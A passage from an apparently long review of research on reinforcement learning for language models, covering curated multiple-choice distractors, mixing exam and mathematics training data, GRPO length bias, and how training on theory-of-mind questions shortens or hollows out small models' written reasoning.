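PubMedQA was the exception. Llama scored 77.6% on it after curation, below both the 78.3% to 78.8% it reached after training without options and the untrained model's 78.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to format, since PubMedQA expects a short answer rather than a letter, but it allows only three answers, so it isn't open-ended either. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Qwen did best on PubMedQA after curation.

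Guo and colleagues repeated the curated runs with three random seeds and got stable averages, 51.83% for Llama and 42.55% for Qwen. They also report repeats of training on the original questions, but those results are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The averages, 48.59% and 39.33%, almost exactly match the untrained models' scores, as do nearly all the individual test scores. The table column may contain results for the wrong models. Until someone resolves this, the repeats confirm the gain over no training but not the smaller gain over ordinary reinforcement learning.

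The source of the distractors mattered little. Llama averaged 52.49% with distractors it wrote itself and between 51.88% and 51.92% with those from four larger models. Selecting distractors based on the other small model's errors instead of the model's own also made little difference. Using Qwen's errors raised Llama's average by 0.24 points, while using Llama's errors lowered Qwen's by 0.67. Developers can therefore curate questions without a stronger model, and there is little evidence that they must tailor the distractors to the model they are training.

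Qwen2.5-14B averaged 52.64% before training, 53.91% after training on the original questions, and between 54.75% and 55.26% after training on curated ones, depending on which model wrote the distractors. Curation added about 1 point, less than for either smaller model.

The same 14-billion-parameter model was also trained on law questions from MMLU-Pro. Over three runs, it averaged 61.72% before training, 68.32% after training on the original questions and 71.05% after training on the curated ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so the 2.73-point advantage is roughly three more correct answers.

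## Mixing multiple-choice questions with mathematics

The experiments so far trained models on one kind of question at a time. Developers who want a general-purpose model usually train it on mathematics as well as exam questions, and the two kinds of training could help or harm each other. *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on each kind alone and on several mixtures, then tried the best mixture on the 32-billion-parameter version. Both were base models without instruction tuning. The experiments date from April 2025, a month before AlphaMed.

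### Six sources of questions

| Source | Subject | Format | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU training set | General | Multiple choice | 99,842 |
| CrossThink-QA | General | Multiple choice | 192,930 |
| Natural Reasoning | General | Open-ended | 100,000 |
| NuminaMath | Mathematics | Open-ended | 87,350 |
| CrossThink-Math | Mathematics | Open-ended | 100,000 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Open-ended | 8,523 |

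The questions in the MMLU training set probably come from older collections such as ARC and RACE, not from the MMLU exam. The set's size matches the "auxiliary" training questions in TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, a catalogue entry for MMLU, and the dataset description in GitCode's *cais mmlu* traces those questions to the older collections. In the copy that Hugging Face's *mmmlu* lists, the RACE file is 154 megabytes and the next largest is less than 2. RACE tests reading comprehension, so its long passages inflate the file size, but it probably supplies most of the questions too. If so, training on this set would mainly reward finding an answer in a passage.

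Language models wrote the two CrossThink sources. Part of CrossThink-QA came from textbooks. For the other part, Qwen2.5 models wrote questions on assigned topics, DeepSeek-R1 answered each one several times, and its most frequent answer became the answer key. The key will be wrong wherever DeepSeek-R1 tends to repeat the same mistake.

A rollout earned a reward only if its answer was correct and it followed the required format, with the reasoning inside thinking tags and the answer in a box. The program compared the boxed text with the answer key word for word. Akter and colleagues therefore dropped open-ended general questions whose answers were longer than ten words and multiple-choice questions whose official answer was missing from the options.

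Training used GRPO with 128 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. Runs on a single source lasted 250 steps, and the main runs lasted 650. A main run covered 83,200 questions, about a seventh of the whole collection.

### Training on one source at a time

Akter and colleagues tested each model on five general exams and two sets of mathematics problems. The general exams were MMLU, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, AGIEval (a collection of entrance and professional exams) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The mathematics sets were MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and AMC23, which has 40 from a school competition. The last column shows the average score across all seven tests.

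| Training source | MATH-500 | AMC23 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.30 | 40.00 | 74.20 | 45.00 | 31.82 | 25.36 | 44.75 |
| MMLU training set | 22.00 | 5.00 | 69.76 | 38.50 | 32.83 | 27.69 | 34.78 |
| CrossThink-QA | 54.20 | 35.00 | 70.45 | 52.41 | 30.81 | 24.57 | 45.65 |
| Natural Reasoning | 68.60 | 42.50 | 68.89 | 31.33 | 33.33 | 22.44 | 44.82 |
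| NuminaMath | 76.20 | 55.00 | 72.94 | 52.05 | 33.84 | 26.97 | 53.06 |
| CrossThink-Math | 77.20 | 50.00 | 53.99 | 28.08 | 18.69 | 16.92 | 41.51 |
| MATH | 78.40 | 50.00 | 63.30 | 31.64 | 21.72 | 18.31 | 45.04 |

Training on the MMLU set cut the MATH-500 score from 48.3% to 22.0%, and the number of AMC23 problems the model solved fell from 16 to 2. Its MMLU score also fell by 4.4 points, which is less surprising if the training questions were mostly reading comprehension.

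The SuperGPQA score instead rose from 25.36% to 27.69%, the best result of any single source. Akter and colleagues take this to suggest that the MMLU set captures broad conceptual knowledge. But a general gain in knowledge seems unlikely, because the same model lost 6.5 points on MMLU-Pro, which also covers many subjects and has long lists of options.

NuminaMath was the most useful single source. It raised the overall average from 44.75 to 53.06 and improved every test except MMLU.

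### Lost skill or a carried-over habit?

The fall on MATH-500 could mean that training damaged the model's ability to do mathematics, or that the model carried over an answering habit from the multiple-choice questions. It might put a letter in the box where the answer should be a number, or answer without working the problem out, as Med-RLVR did on some medical questions. If a habit like this caused the fall, the ability would still be there, and a little more training might restore the score.

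Akter and colleagues conclude only that the MMLU set alone is insufficient for generalisation. They don't report response lengths for this run or break down its errors. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) sorts a model's mistakes on MATH-500 into format errors and reasoning errors. Sorting this run's errors the same way would help to show how often the model boxed a letter, and response lengths would show whether it had stopped writing out its working.

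The mathematics runs provide some evidence that answering habits carry over. After training on CrossThink-Math, the model got 37 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right (18.7%), and after training on MATH it got 43 right (21.7%). Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, and the lower score is about two standard errors below that. Most likely the model often failed to box a letter, perhaps because it had learned to box numbers and formulas.

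Training on multiple-choice questions doesn't always harm mathematics. CrossThink-QA contains only multiple-choice questions, yet training on it raised the MATH-500 score to 54.2%, though the model solved two fewer AMC23 problems. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in science and technical subjects, and its MATH-500 score rose from 41.8% to 62.6%. Training on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars raised the score by 24.2 points, more than the science questions did. Neither the science questions nor the puzzles teach much mathematics, so the model probably became better at using mathematics it already knew.

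A science question often requires some reasoning, while a reading-comprehension question may require none once the model has read the passage. That might explain why the MMLU set did much more damage than CrossThink-QA, but Akter and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) studied how easily a model recovers mathematical ability it has lost. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on programming, mathematics, SuperGPQA questions and creative writing, in that order. Its average score on competition mathematics was 66.49% after the mathematics stage, 59.90% after SuperGPQA and 57.66% after creative writing. A short return to mathematics training raised it to 66.04%.

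Ding and colleagues also recovered some of the mathematical ability without any training, by undoing the changes that the SuperGPQA stage had made to a selected 9.8% of the network. This restored 57% of the accuracy lost in that stage and lowered the general-knowledge score by only 0.13 points. At least part of the ability had therefore survived, so the model did not have to relearn all of it. When the model was trained only on SuperGPQA, its mathematics score rose from 43.19% to 55.31%, so this training was not harmful in itself.

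A carried-over habit is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the fall from 48.3% to 22.0%. The evidence is indirect, though, since Ding and colleagues used a different model and saw a much smaller loss.

### What the mixtures added

Akter and colleagues next trained on six mixtures, and also on the mathematics sources alone and the general sources alone. The first two columns of figures below give the percentages of training questions that were multiple-choice and that were mathematics. The other columns give average accuracy.

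| Training questions | Multiple choice | Maths | Five general tests | Two maths tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.99 | 44.15 | 44.75 |
| Sources in proportion to size | 50 | 33 | 50.52 | 68.50 | 55.66 |
| Two parts general, one part maths | 49 | 34 | 52.84 | 71.30 | 58.12 |
| One part general, two parts maths | 25 | 66 | 51.75 | 72.65 | 57.72 |
| Two parts multiple-choice, one part open-ended | 66 | 23 | 52.04 | 69.00 | 56.89 |
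| One part multiple-choice, two parts open-ended | 34 | 44 | 52.31 | 70.45 | 57.49 |
| Sources weighted by their single-source results | 30 | 53 | 51.63 | 70.25 | 56.95 |
| Mathematics alone | 0 | 100 | 51.23 | 74.30 | 57.82 |
| General questions alone | 75 | 0 | 49.18 | 63.60 | 53.30 |

The damage from the MMLU set disappeared when it was mixed with other questions. The MATH-500 score reached 72.2% even in the run on general questions alone, where the MMLU set made up a quarter of the training.

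The best mixture had two general questions for every mathematics question. Its overall average was 58.12, compared with 57.82 for training on mathematics alone, a gap of 0.30 points. The paper's text gives the advantage in "average reasoning accuracy" as 1.61%, which matches the gap on the five general tests (52.84 against 51.23). The mixture was 3 points behind on the two mathematics tests, which cancels most of that lead in the overall average. Each AMC23 problem changes the overall average by 0.36 points, so one more correct answer would have put the mathematics-only model first.

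The table also includes two nearly identical mixtures, whose results suggest how much scores vary between training runs. Two-thirds of the whole collection was general questions, so mixing the sources in proportion to their size gives almost the same mixture as two parts general to one part mathematics. No source's share differs by more than 0.4 percentage points. Yet one run averaged 2.46 points higher than the other and was ahead on all seven tests. The mixtures are too similar to explain this convincingly, though Akter and colleagues present it as a benefit of the better mixture. Unless the runs differed in some unreported way, chance alone can change the average by more than most of the gaps between mixtures.

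Stronger evidence for mixing comes from a second model, Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters and a different architecture. After 200 steps, the two-to-one mixture was 1.88 points ahead of mathematics alone on the general tests and 3.9 points behind on the mathematics tests. Akter and colleagues also retested the two Qwen models with eight randomly sampled answers per question, and the mixture led by 2.7 points on the general tests. Retesting reduces the effect of luck in the answers but not in the training. The general questions probably raise scores on the general tests by a couple of points and lower mathematics scores somewhat. The results don't show which of the six mixtures is best.

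Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They trained one model on mathematics, multiple-choice science and logic puzzles together, and it scored 40.0% on science and 80.4% on mathematics. Models trained on a single subject scored 38.3% on science and 82.8% on mathematics. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that training on an equal mixture of six subjects generally matched or beat training on the tested subject alone, but the mixture also had six times as many questions.

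NVIDIA has since made mixed training its normal practice. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model trained on 135,000 multiple-choice questions alongside mathematics, programming and other tasks, and reports that training on one kind of task often caused losses on other tasks that the model couldn't recover from. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which used 21 kinds of task, also reports severe losses from training on only one. Ding and colleagues, however, reversed most of the loss in mathematics by briefly returning to mathematics training.

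### Shorter answers, and longer ones for mathematics

After training on the mixture, the model's correct answers on MMLU averaged 229 tokens, compared with 351 after training on mathematics alone. To see whether length varied with the subject, Akter and colleagues compared correct answers on the general and mathematics tests. They included Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another group had trained from the same Qwen base, mainly on mathematics. The table gives average tokens per correct answer. The Nemotron-H figures are averages across the separate tests.

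| Model and training | General tests | Maths tests | Change for maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-to-one mixture | 385 | 622 | +61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics alone | 639 | 731 | +14% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 1,115 | 1,257 | +13% |
| Nemotron-H, two-to-one mixture | 441 | 450 | +2% |
| Nemotron-H, mathematics alone | 646 | 555 | −14% |

Akter and colleagues take this as evidence that varied training teaches a model to write long answers only when the question needs them. The shortening carried over to Nemotron-H, whose correct answers were 28.5% shorter with the mixture, but the lengthening for mathematics almost disappeared. The mixture still made mathematics answers longer relative to general ones, but only because the model trained on mathematics alone gave shorter answers to mathematics questions than to general ones.

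The model may have learned to write less whenever a question lists options, rather than adjusting length to the subject, because most of the general tests offer lettered options and the mathematics tests don't. Testing it on mathematics problems with and without options would separate the two explanations. When Cheng and colleagues trained on one subject at a time, responses grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in programming, logic and questions about tables.

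None of this amounts to reasoning collapse, since an answer of 229 tokens has room for several sentences of argument, and training on the mixture gave a slightly higher MMLU score than training on mathematics alone. Long answers weren't a sign of success, as wrong answers averaged 3.6 times the length of correct ones.

### Removing the options, or the text of the answer

In one of two further experiments on the format of the training questions, Akter and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions in the size-proportional mixture. The overall average rose from 55.66 to 56.87. They suggest that the model could no longer earn rewards by guessing and had to rely on reasoning.

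The evidence for this is weak. Two extra AMC23 problems account for 0.71 of the 1.21-point gain, and three of the seven scores fell. The result also depends on which of the two nearly identical mixtures serves as the baseline. The mixture not used as the baseline here kept its options and scored 58.12, 1.25 points higher than the run without options. Guo and colleagues compared removing options with improving the distractors, and found that removal helped only one of their two smaller models.

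The other experiment used only general questions, most of them multiple-choice, and varied what the model had to put in the box. One version required the letter and text of the option, and the other required only the letter. Using the letter alone gave a higher average score, 54.50 compared with 53.30, and higher scores on six of the seven tests.

The likely reason is the word-for-word comparison. Akter and colleagues give the example of the answer key "(A) Sky is blue". A model that chooses A but words the text slightly differently gets no reward, so training can push it away from a correct choice. A checker that compares only the letter avoids this problem.

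This result also affects the comparison of mixtures, because the run on general questions alone in that table used the longer answers. That run scored 49.18 on general tests, against 51.23 for mathematics alone. Akter and colleagues call this counterintuitive and infer that a model needs mathematics to do its best on general exams. When the answer is only the letter, training on general questions alone gives 50.95, and the gap shrinks from 2.05 points to 0.28. Most of the original gap may therefore come from a strict checker.

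### Harder questions for a larger model

For the 32-billion-parameter model, Akter and colleagues tried removing easy questions from the two-to-one mixture. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the questions without examples in the prompt and kept only those it got wrong.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Five general tests | Two maths tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.95 | 52.78 | 54.33 |
| All questions | 62.20 | 74.95 | 65.84 |
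| Only questions the smaller model got wrong | 63.39 | 79.50 | 67.99 |

The filter raised scores on all seven tests and added 2.15 points overall. Half of that gain comes from solving three more AMC23 problems. The consistent improvement could still be due to chance, because the two nearly identical 7-billion-parameter mixtures also differed in the same direction on every test. Repeating the comparison with another random seed would help test this.

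Training AlphaMed only on hard questions, by contrast, lowered its scores on ordinary medical exams. But those questions were hard for the same model that was being trained. A model more than four times as large can often answer questions that a 7-billion-parameter model gets wrong, so it can still learn from them. The filter does, however, discard some useful questions that the smaller model answered correctly only by guessing.

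Harder training questions can also lower scores in other subjects. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a harder selection of mathematics problems, it scored 6.3 points higher on AMC competition problems than when trained on the unfiltered problems, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming. Akter and colleagues tested their filtered model only on exams and mathematics, so they would have missed a similar loss in programming.

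## Questions about other people's beliefs: higher scores, shorter reasoning

Training on exam questions shortened the responses of several models, but most of them still wrote out an argument. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, instead trained five models on short stories about who believes what. By the end of training, the smallest models wrote almost no reasoning, although their scores had roughly doubled or more.

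### Beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to other people. A classic test of it is the false-belief story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it.

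Test writers make such questions harder by nesting the beliefs. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks the marble is, and a second-order question asks where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is. The Hi-ToM benchmark includes questions up to the fourth order. In one story, five people enter a room where a tomato is in a red envelope. Ella leaves first. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves, followed by Benjamin. Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves, and William puts it back in the red envelope. Later, Benjamin tells Ella in private that the tomato is in the bathtub. The fourth-order question asks where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer is the red envelope, because the tomato was there when Ella left and Gracie doesn't know about the private conversation.

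These questions don't always come with lettered options, but the possible answers are still limited to a small set, usually the containers in the story. The tomato story has three containers, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. Lu and colleagues had the model answer in words, then used a pattern-matching rule to search its response for the official answer, which may be one word in a full sentence.

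### Training on 3,200 questions

The five models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, plus a 7-billion-parameter variant, 7B-1M, that can read up to a million tokens. Lu and colleagues generated 2,000 training questions with Hi-ToM's script, none of them above the third order, and kept 600 fourth-order questions for testing. They took another 1,200 questions from ExploreToM, which was built by searching for sequences of events that language models find hard to follow. They left out its yes-or-no questions because "yes" was correct far more often than "no", a bias that had impaired learning in early trials.

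Training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and ran for 800 steps, or two passes through the data. Answers in the right layout scored 3 points if correct and −1 if wrong, and answers in an invalid layout scored −3. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of each model on just the answers to the same questions.

| Qwen2.5 model | Fourth-order: before | After GRPO | After SFT | Hi-ToM: before | After GRPO | After SFT |
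|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.83% | 85.83% | 88.17% | 30.33% | 70.83% | 81.00% |
| 1.5B | 25.17% | 89.33% | 86.17% | 40.67% | 79.17% | 80.50% |
| 3B | 27.50% | 88.17% | 92.67% | 39.17% | 81.17% | 87.00% |
| 7B | 28.83% | 82.83% | 94.00% | 52.17% | 83.33% | 87.33% |
| 7B-1M | 17.83% | 94.50% | 93.67% | 40.67% | 84.50% | 86.50% |

The untrained models formatted their answers differently from the trained ones, which may explain some of the rise in scores but is unlikely to explain 60 points of it.

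The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on Hi-ToM became 88.4% shorter, while its accuracy rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. Responses also became much shorter in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models but stayed about the same length in the 7-billion-parameter models.

Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, which gives a model no practice in reasoning, did about as well as reinforcement learning. It scored higher on Hi-ToM at every model size and on the fourth-order questions at three of the five sizes. With only 800 training questions, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.83% on the fourth-order questions.

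SFT cut scores on grade-school mathematics to nearly zero, while reinforcement learning lowered them by at most 2.8 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still solved 67.48% of the mathematics problems when the prompt asked it to think step by step. It had probably kept the ability to work through a problem and only stopped doing so on belief questions or under the training prompt.

### What remained of the reasoning

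Lu and colleagues print four trained models' responses to the tomato question. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt, but its answer was right. The 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote one sentence, which left William and Benjamin out of the chain and put the tomato in the bathtub. The 3-billion-parameter model got the right answer in three sentences, one of which wrongly stated that the tomato was still in the envelope when Benjamin last saw it. Only 7B-1M's response followed the moves in order and addressed who had seen them, but it was repetitive and twice mentioned a conversation between Mila and Ella that isn't in the story.

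GPT-4.1 rated the reasoning on the fourth-order questions for coherence and factual accuracy, on a combined scale from 0 to 1. Training raised the rating of 7B-1M from 0.515 to 0.717 and that of the 3-billion-parameter model from 0.423 to 0.598. The 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning became shorter but, by this measure, better, so "collapse" describes the two smallest models more accurately. But GPT-4.1 was given the correct answer, so it may have given higher ratings to reasoning that reached it. The ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 received the highest rating, 0.826, but answered only 58.67% of the questions correctly, while the trained 7B-1M answered 94.50% correctly.

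In a second test, Lu and colleagues gave the models' reasoning to GPT-4o-mini along with the question. GPT-4o-mini got 30.5% of the fourth-order questions right without any reasoning, 91.83% with 7B-1M's reasoning, and 76.17% with the 3-billion-parameter model's. Lu and colleagues then removed the last sentence of the reasoning, because it often states the answer, and the scores fell to 77.33% and 55.83%.

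The score of 77.33% probably overstates how much of the reasoning GPT-4o-mini could use. In 7B-1M's response to the tomato question, deleting the last sentence leaves three statements that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope, and GPT-4o-mini could have repeated them. A stricter test would remove every sentence that links a person in the question to the correct container.

Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, ran a similar test with models trained to write one if-then rule before answering. Rules from models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Rules from larger models raised it, though the 3-billion-parameter model's rules didn't help on Hi-ToM. Both experiments suggest that small models can learn to answer correctly while writing reasoning that is of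 little use to others.

### How the loss treats long and short responses

The reward in these experiments doesn't mention length, so something else must have made the responses shorter. One candidate is a detail of GRPO. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, training increases the quantity

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\left(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old one. Because of the division by $L_i$, each token has a weight of only $A_i/L_i$. If half the rollouts are correct, so that the advantages are +1 and −1, the weights are:

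| Response | 50 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0200 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong | −0.0200 | −0.0025 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from AlphaMed's, drew attention to this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Training favours short responses among the correct ones, because their tokens get the strongest push upwards, and long responses among the wrong ones, because their tokens get the weakest push downwards. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but the team found this division in the code of all five open PPO implementations they checked, including veRL, the software that Lu and colleagues used for their GRPO training.

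To correct the problem, Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Schumann and Riezler later built on the resulting algorithm, Dr. GRPO. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, responses at first grew longer with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had levelled off. Wrong responses were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. So dividing by length affects the length of responses, but in this experiment it made them longer.

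Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this account is incomplete, because a longer response also has more tokens to add up. In the table above, 400 tokens at 0.0025 and 50 tokens at 0.02 both add up to 1. They argue that GRPO makes the token that ends a response less likely when the response is wrong, so the model tends to keep writing, and more likely when the response is right. They also show that, of two correct responses of different lengths, training usually reinforces the first token of the shorter one more strongly. That token may determine whether the model starts an argument or states an answer.

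For PPO they derive a similar result. With the usual settings, the average loss on a response of $T$ tokens is roughly

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus what the second network predicted, and $\lambda$, typically 0.95, controls how far back the reward reaches. If $R$ is −1, a response of 100 tokens has a loss of 0.2 and one of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.02. If $R$ is positive, the shorter response has the lower loss.

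Their experiments fit the idea that length depends on whether the model can solve the questions. They trained a small reasoning model on sets of four competition problems that it solved between 16% and 37.5% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. A short PPO run on eight mathematics problems also shortened responses to multiple-choice questions in science and engineering, from 2,597 tokens to 821, and raised accuracy from 40.6% to 53.1%.

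*RL in Name Only?*, a critique published in May 2025 by Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to the thinking part of a response. The checker never reads the thinking, which therefore acts like an addition to the prompt that makes some answers more likely. Training gives the most weight to correct answers that follow little thinking. How far the thinking can shrink depends on how often the model is right without it. Samineni and colleagues expect some reasoning to remain in most cases, because a model can seldom solve hard questions with none. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, responses grew longer mainly because the wrong ones did, while the correct ones changed little in length. In a later version of the paper, the responses of a model trained only on its correct responses stayed about the same length throughout training.

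### Why a length bias isn't enough

Under GRPO, a model that is usually right won't necessarily write less, although these arguments all seem to predict that it will. This is because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Short responses gain more than long ones when they are right but also lose more when they are wrong.

Suppose that half of a large group's rollouts have 50 tokens and half have 400, and that 80% of all rollouts are correct. The average weight on each token is then:

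| Accuracy of short responses | Accuracy of long responses | Weight per token, short | Weight per token, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 75% | +0.0025 | −0.0003 |
| 75% | 85% | −0.0025 | +0.0003 |

If short and long responses are equally accurate, dividing by length does not, on average, make responses shorter or longer. It has an effect when their accuracy differs, because it makes training more sensitive to the accuracy of the short ones. A lasting move towards short responses therefore needs a further cause, such as short responses being right slightly more often.

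This could explain why only the smaller models' responses shrank. A 3-billion-parameter model is likely to make mistakes when tracking five people, as in its response about the tomato, and each extra sentence is another chance to break the layout. A 7-billion-parameter model makes fewer such mistakes, so its reasoning may have raised its reward on balance. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by comparing the accuracy of short and long rollouts early in training, separately for each model.

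The KL penalty is another possible cause, since it still applies when a group's rollouts are all right or all wrong. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four problems that their model never solved, and its responses soon fell below 80 tokens. They suggest that short responses incur a smaller penalty. The penalty could also shorten responses late in training on belief questions, when many groups are entirely correct.

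Oh and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that very short reasoning can arise without the division by length. They weighted every token equally, as *DAPO* does, rather than averaging within each response first, and their 0.5-billion-parameter model still wrote one-line reasoning, in one case just restating its answer. They don't give the length before training, so this doesn't show that responses shrank. Their models also scored far lower on Hi-ToM than Lu and colleagues' did, with the 0.5-billion-parameter model reaching only 10.0% and the 7-billion-parameter model 46.1% with free-form reasoning. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Oh and colleagues trained on 720 Hi-ToM questions and their models scored far lower before training too, but Lu and colleagues' very high scores may depend on the set-up.

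### Do the questions need reasoning at all?

A simpler explanation is that the models stopped reasoning because these questions hardly require it. If a model can learn to give the right answer directly, dropping the reasoning doesn't lower its score, and even a weak push towards brevity will eventually remove it. Weak distractors on exam questions also led to shorter responses, probably for a similar reason.

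The strongest evidence for this comes from the stories. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that a single rule gives the right answer to 95% of Hi-ToM questions and 99% of those of the third and fourth order. The rule is to name the place where the object was when one particular person left. In the tomato story, that person is Ella, the first of the four people in the question to leave. Because she left before Gracie, William and Benjamin, none of them can think that she saw a later move. The rule therefore gives the right answer without any need to work through the four beliefs one by one.

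The rule also helps to explain why the fourth-order questions were not harder than the rest. If a question names four of the five people in a room at random, there is an 80% chance that it includes the first person to leave, so the answer is usually where the object was when that person left. If it names only one person, the chance is 20%. Four of the five models that Lu and colleagues trained with GRPO did better on the fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, although they had never trained on that order. When Zhong and colleagues trained on Hi-ToM, scores were also higher on the third and fourth orders (over 95%) than on the first and second (89.5%).

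They also trained models with and without written reasoning. On ExploreToM, which has shortcuts too, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.1% without reasoning and 94.3% with it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 95.8% and 93.2%. Reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, which is when GRPO would shorten responses. On OpenToM, where their audit found no shortcuts, reasoning raised the larger model's score from 78.7% to 89.1% and the smaller one's from 60.1% to 83.0%. Written reasoning can therefore help with questions about beliefs when there is no simpler way to reach the answer. These scores don't show whether the models can also handle new belief tests.

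Other results point the same way. When Oh and colleagues asked for one sentence of reasoning on Hi-ToM, the average length dropped from about 69 tokens to 26, and accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +4.4 points depending on the model. With 180 test questions, differences of that size could be chance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models built for long reasoning generally do no better on theory-of-mind tasks than their ordinary counterparts, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improves their scores. (Confusingly, the paper also uses "reasoning collapse" for errors that accompany long, slow thinking.)

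The need for reasoning and the form of the loss are best seen as parts of one explanation. The questions determine whether a model can drop its reasoning without scoring worse, and the training algorithm affects whether and how quickly it does so. Neither factor explains why the 7-billion-parameter models' responses stayed the same length, since those models trained on the same questions with the same algorithm.

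### Reasoning that does no work

Those larger models may no longer have needed their reasoning either, but nothing pushed them to drop it. Researchers call such leftovers vestigial reasoning, after organs that lost their function during evolution. GRPO reinforces whatever the model wrote before a correct answer, whether or not it helped. At first, good reasoning may make the right answer more likely. Once the model can find the answer directly, responses with and without reasoning succeed equally often. On average, training then stops pushing the model towards or away from reasoning, so the reasoning can persist as a habit.

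Small models can answer correctly even when their written reasoning doesn't work. The copied placeholder is the clearest example. Oh and colleagues give others from their 0.5-billion-parameter model, which wrote "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket" and then correctly answered that Noah would look for a sweater in the bucket. In another story, it reasoned that because a programmer had noticed some donuts, she believed her code had no errors. These rules mention a relevant name or object, so they may still have helped the model reach the answer, but their stated logic can't have produced it.

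It is harder to tell whether 7B-1M used its much more sensible reasoning to reach its answers. The test with GPT-4o-mini shows that the reasoning contains information another model can use, but not that 7B-1M used it. A model that had already settled on an answer could write an equally informative explanation. A direct test would be to delete the reasoning, or replace it with reasoning that leads to a different container, and check whether the model's answer changes. If 7B-1M still answered nearly all the fourth-order questions correctly with its reasoning deleted, its long responses would be no better evidence of reasoning than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's short ones.

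## Questions about other people's beliefs: do the gains reach new tests?

The models that Lu and colleagues trained also improved on ToMi, a set of belief questions that was not in their training data. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 54.65% to 73.99%, and the other four models gained between 22 and 32 points.

This result may not show transfer to a new kind of test, because ToMi's stories look much like Hi-ToM's. He, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted an earlier story-writing script for *HI-TOM* and followed ToMi in designing their questions and irrelevant sentences. A pattern that works on one test may well work on the other, so later experimenters looked for tests that differed more from the training data.

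### Seven combinations of training data

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three collections of theory-of-mind questions, using 900 questions from each. They trained one model on each collection, one on each pair and one on all three. Hi-ToM uses stories generated from templates and, in its original form, gives 15 options per question. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and its training questions had two possible answers. For ExploreToM, they used a version whose stories a language model had rewritten as natural narratives.

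A correct answer earned 1 point and a valid layout earned 0.1. The algorithm, REINFORCE++, compares each reward with the average for the whole batch, not with other rollouts on the same question. Training ran for ten epochs, and Sarangi and Salam kept the version of each model that did best on validation questions.

No model was trained on OpenToM or the FANToM list questions, which were held back for testing. OpenToM has longer stories written by a language model. The FANToM list questions use the same kind of conversation as the training questions, but the model must name every character who knows a certain fact or could answer a certain question.

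| Training | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct prompt | 40.6 | 20.5 | 60.5 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| None, step-by-step prompt | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
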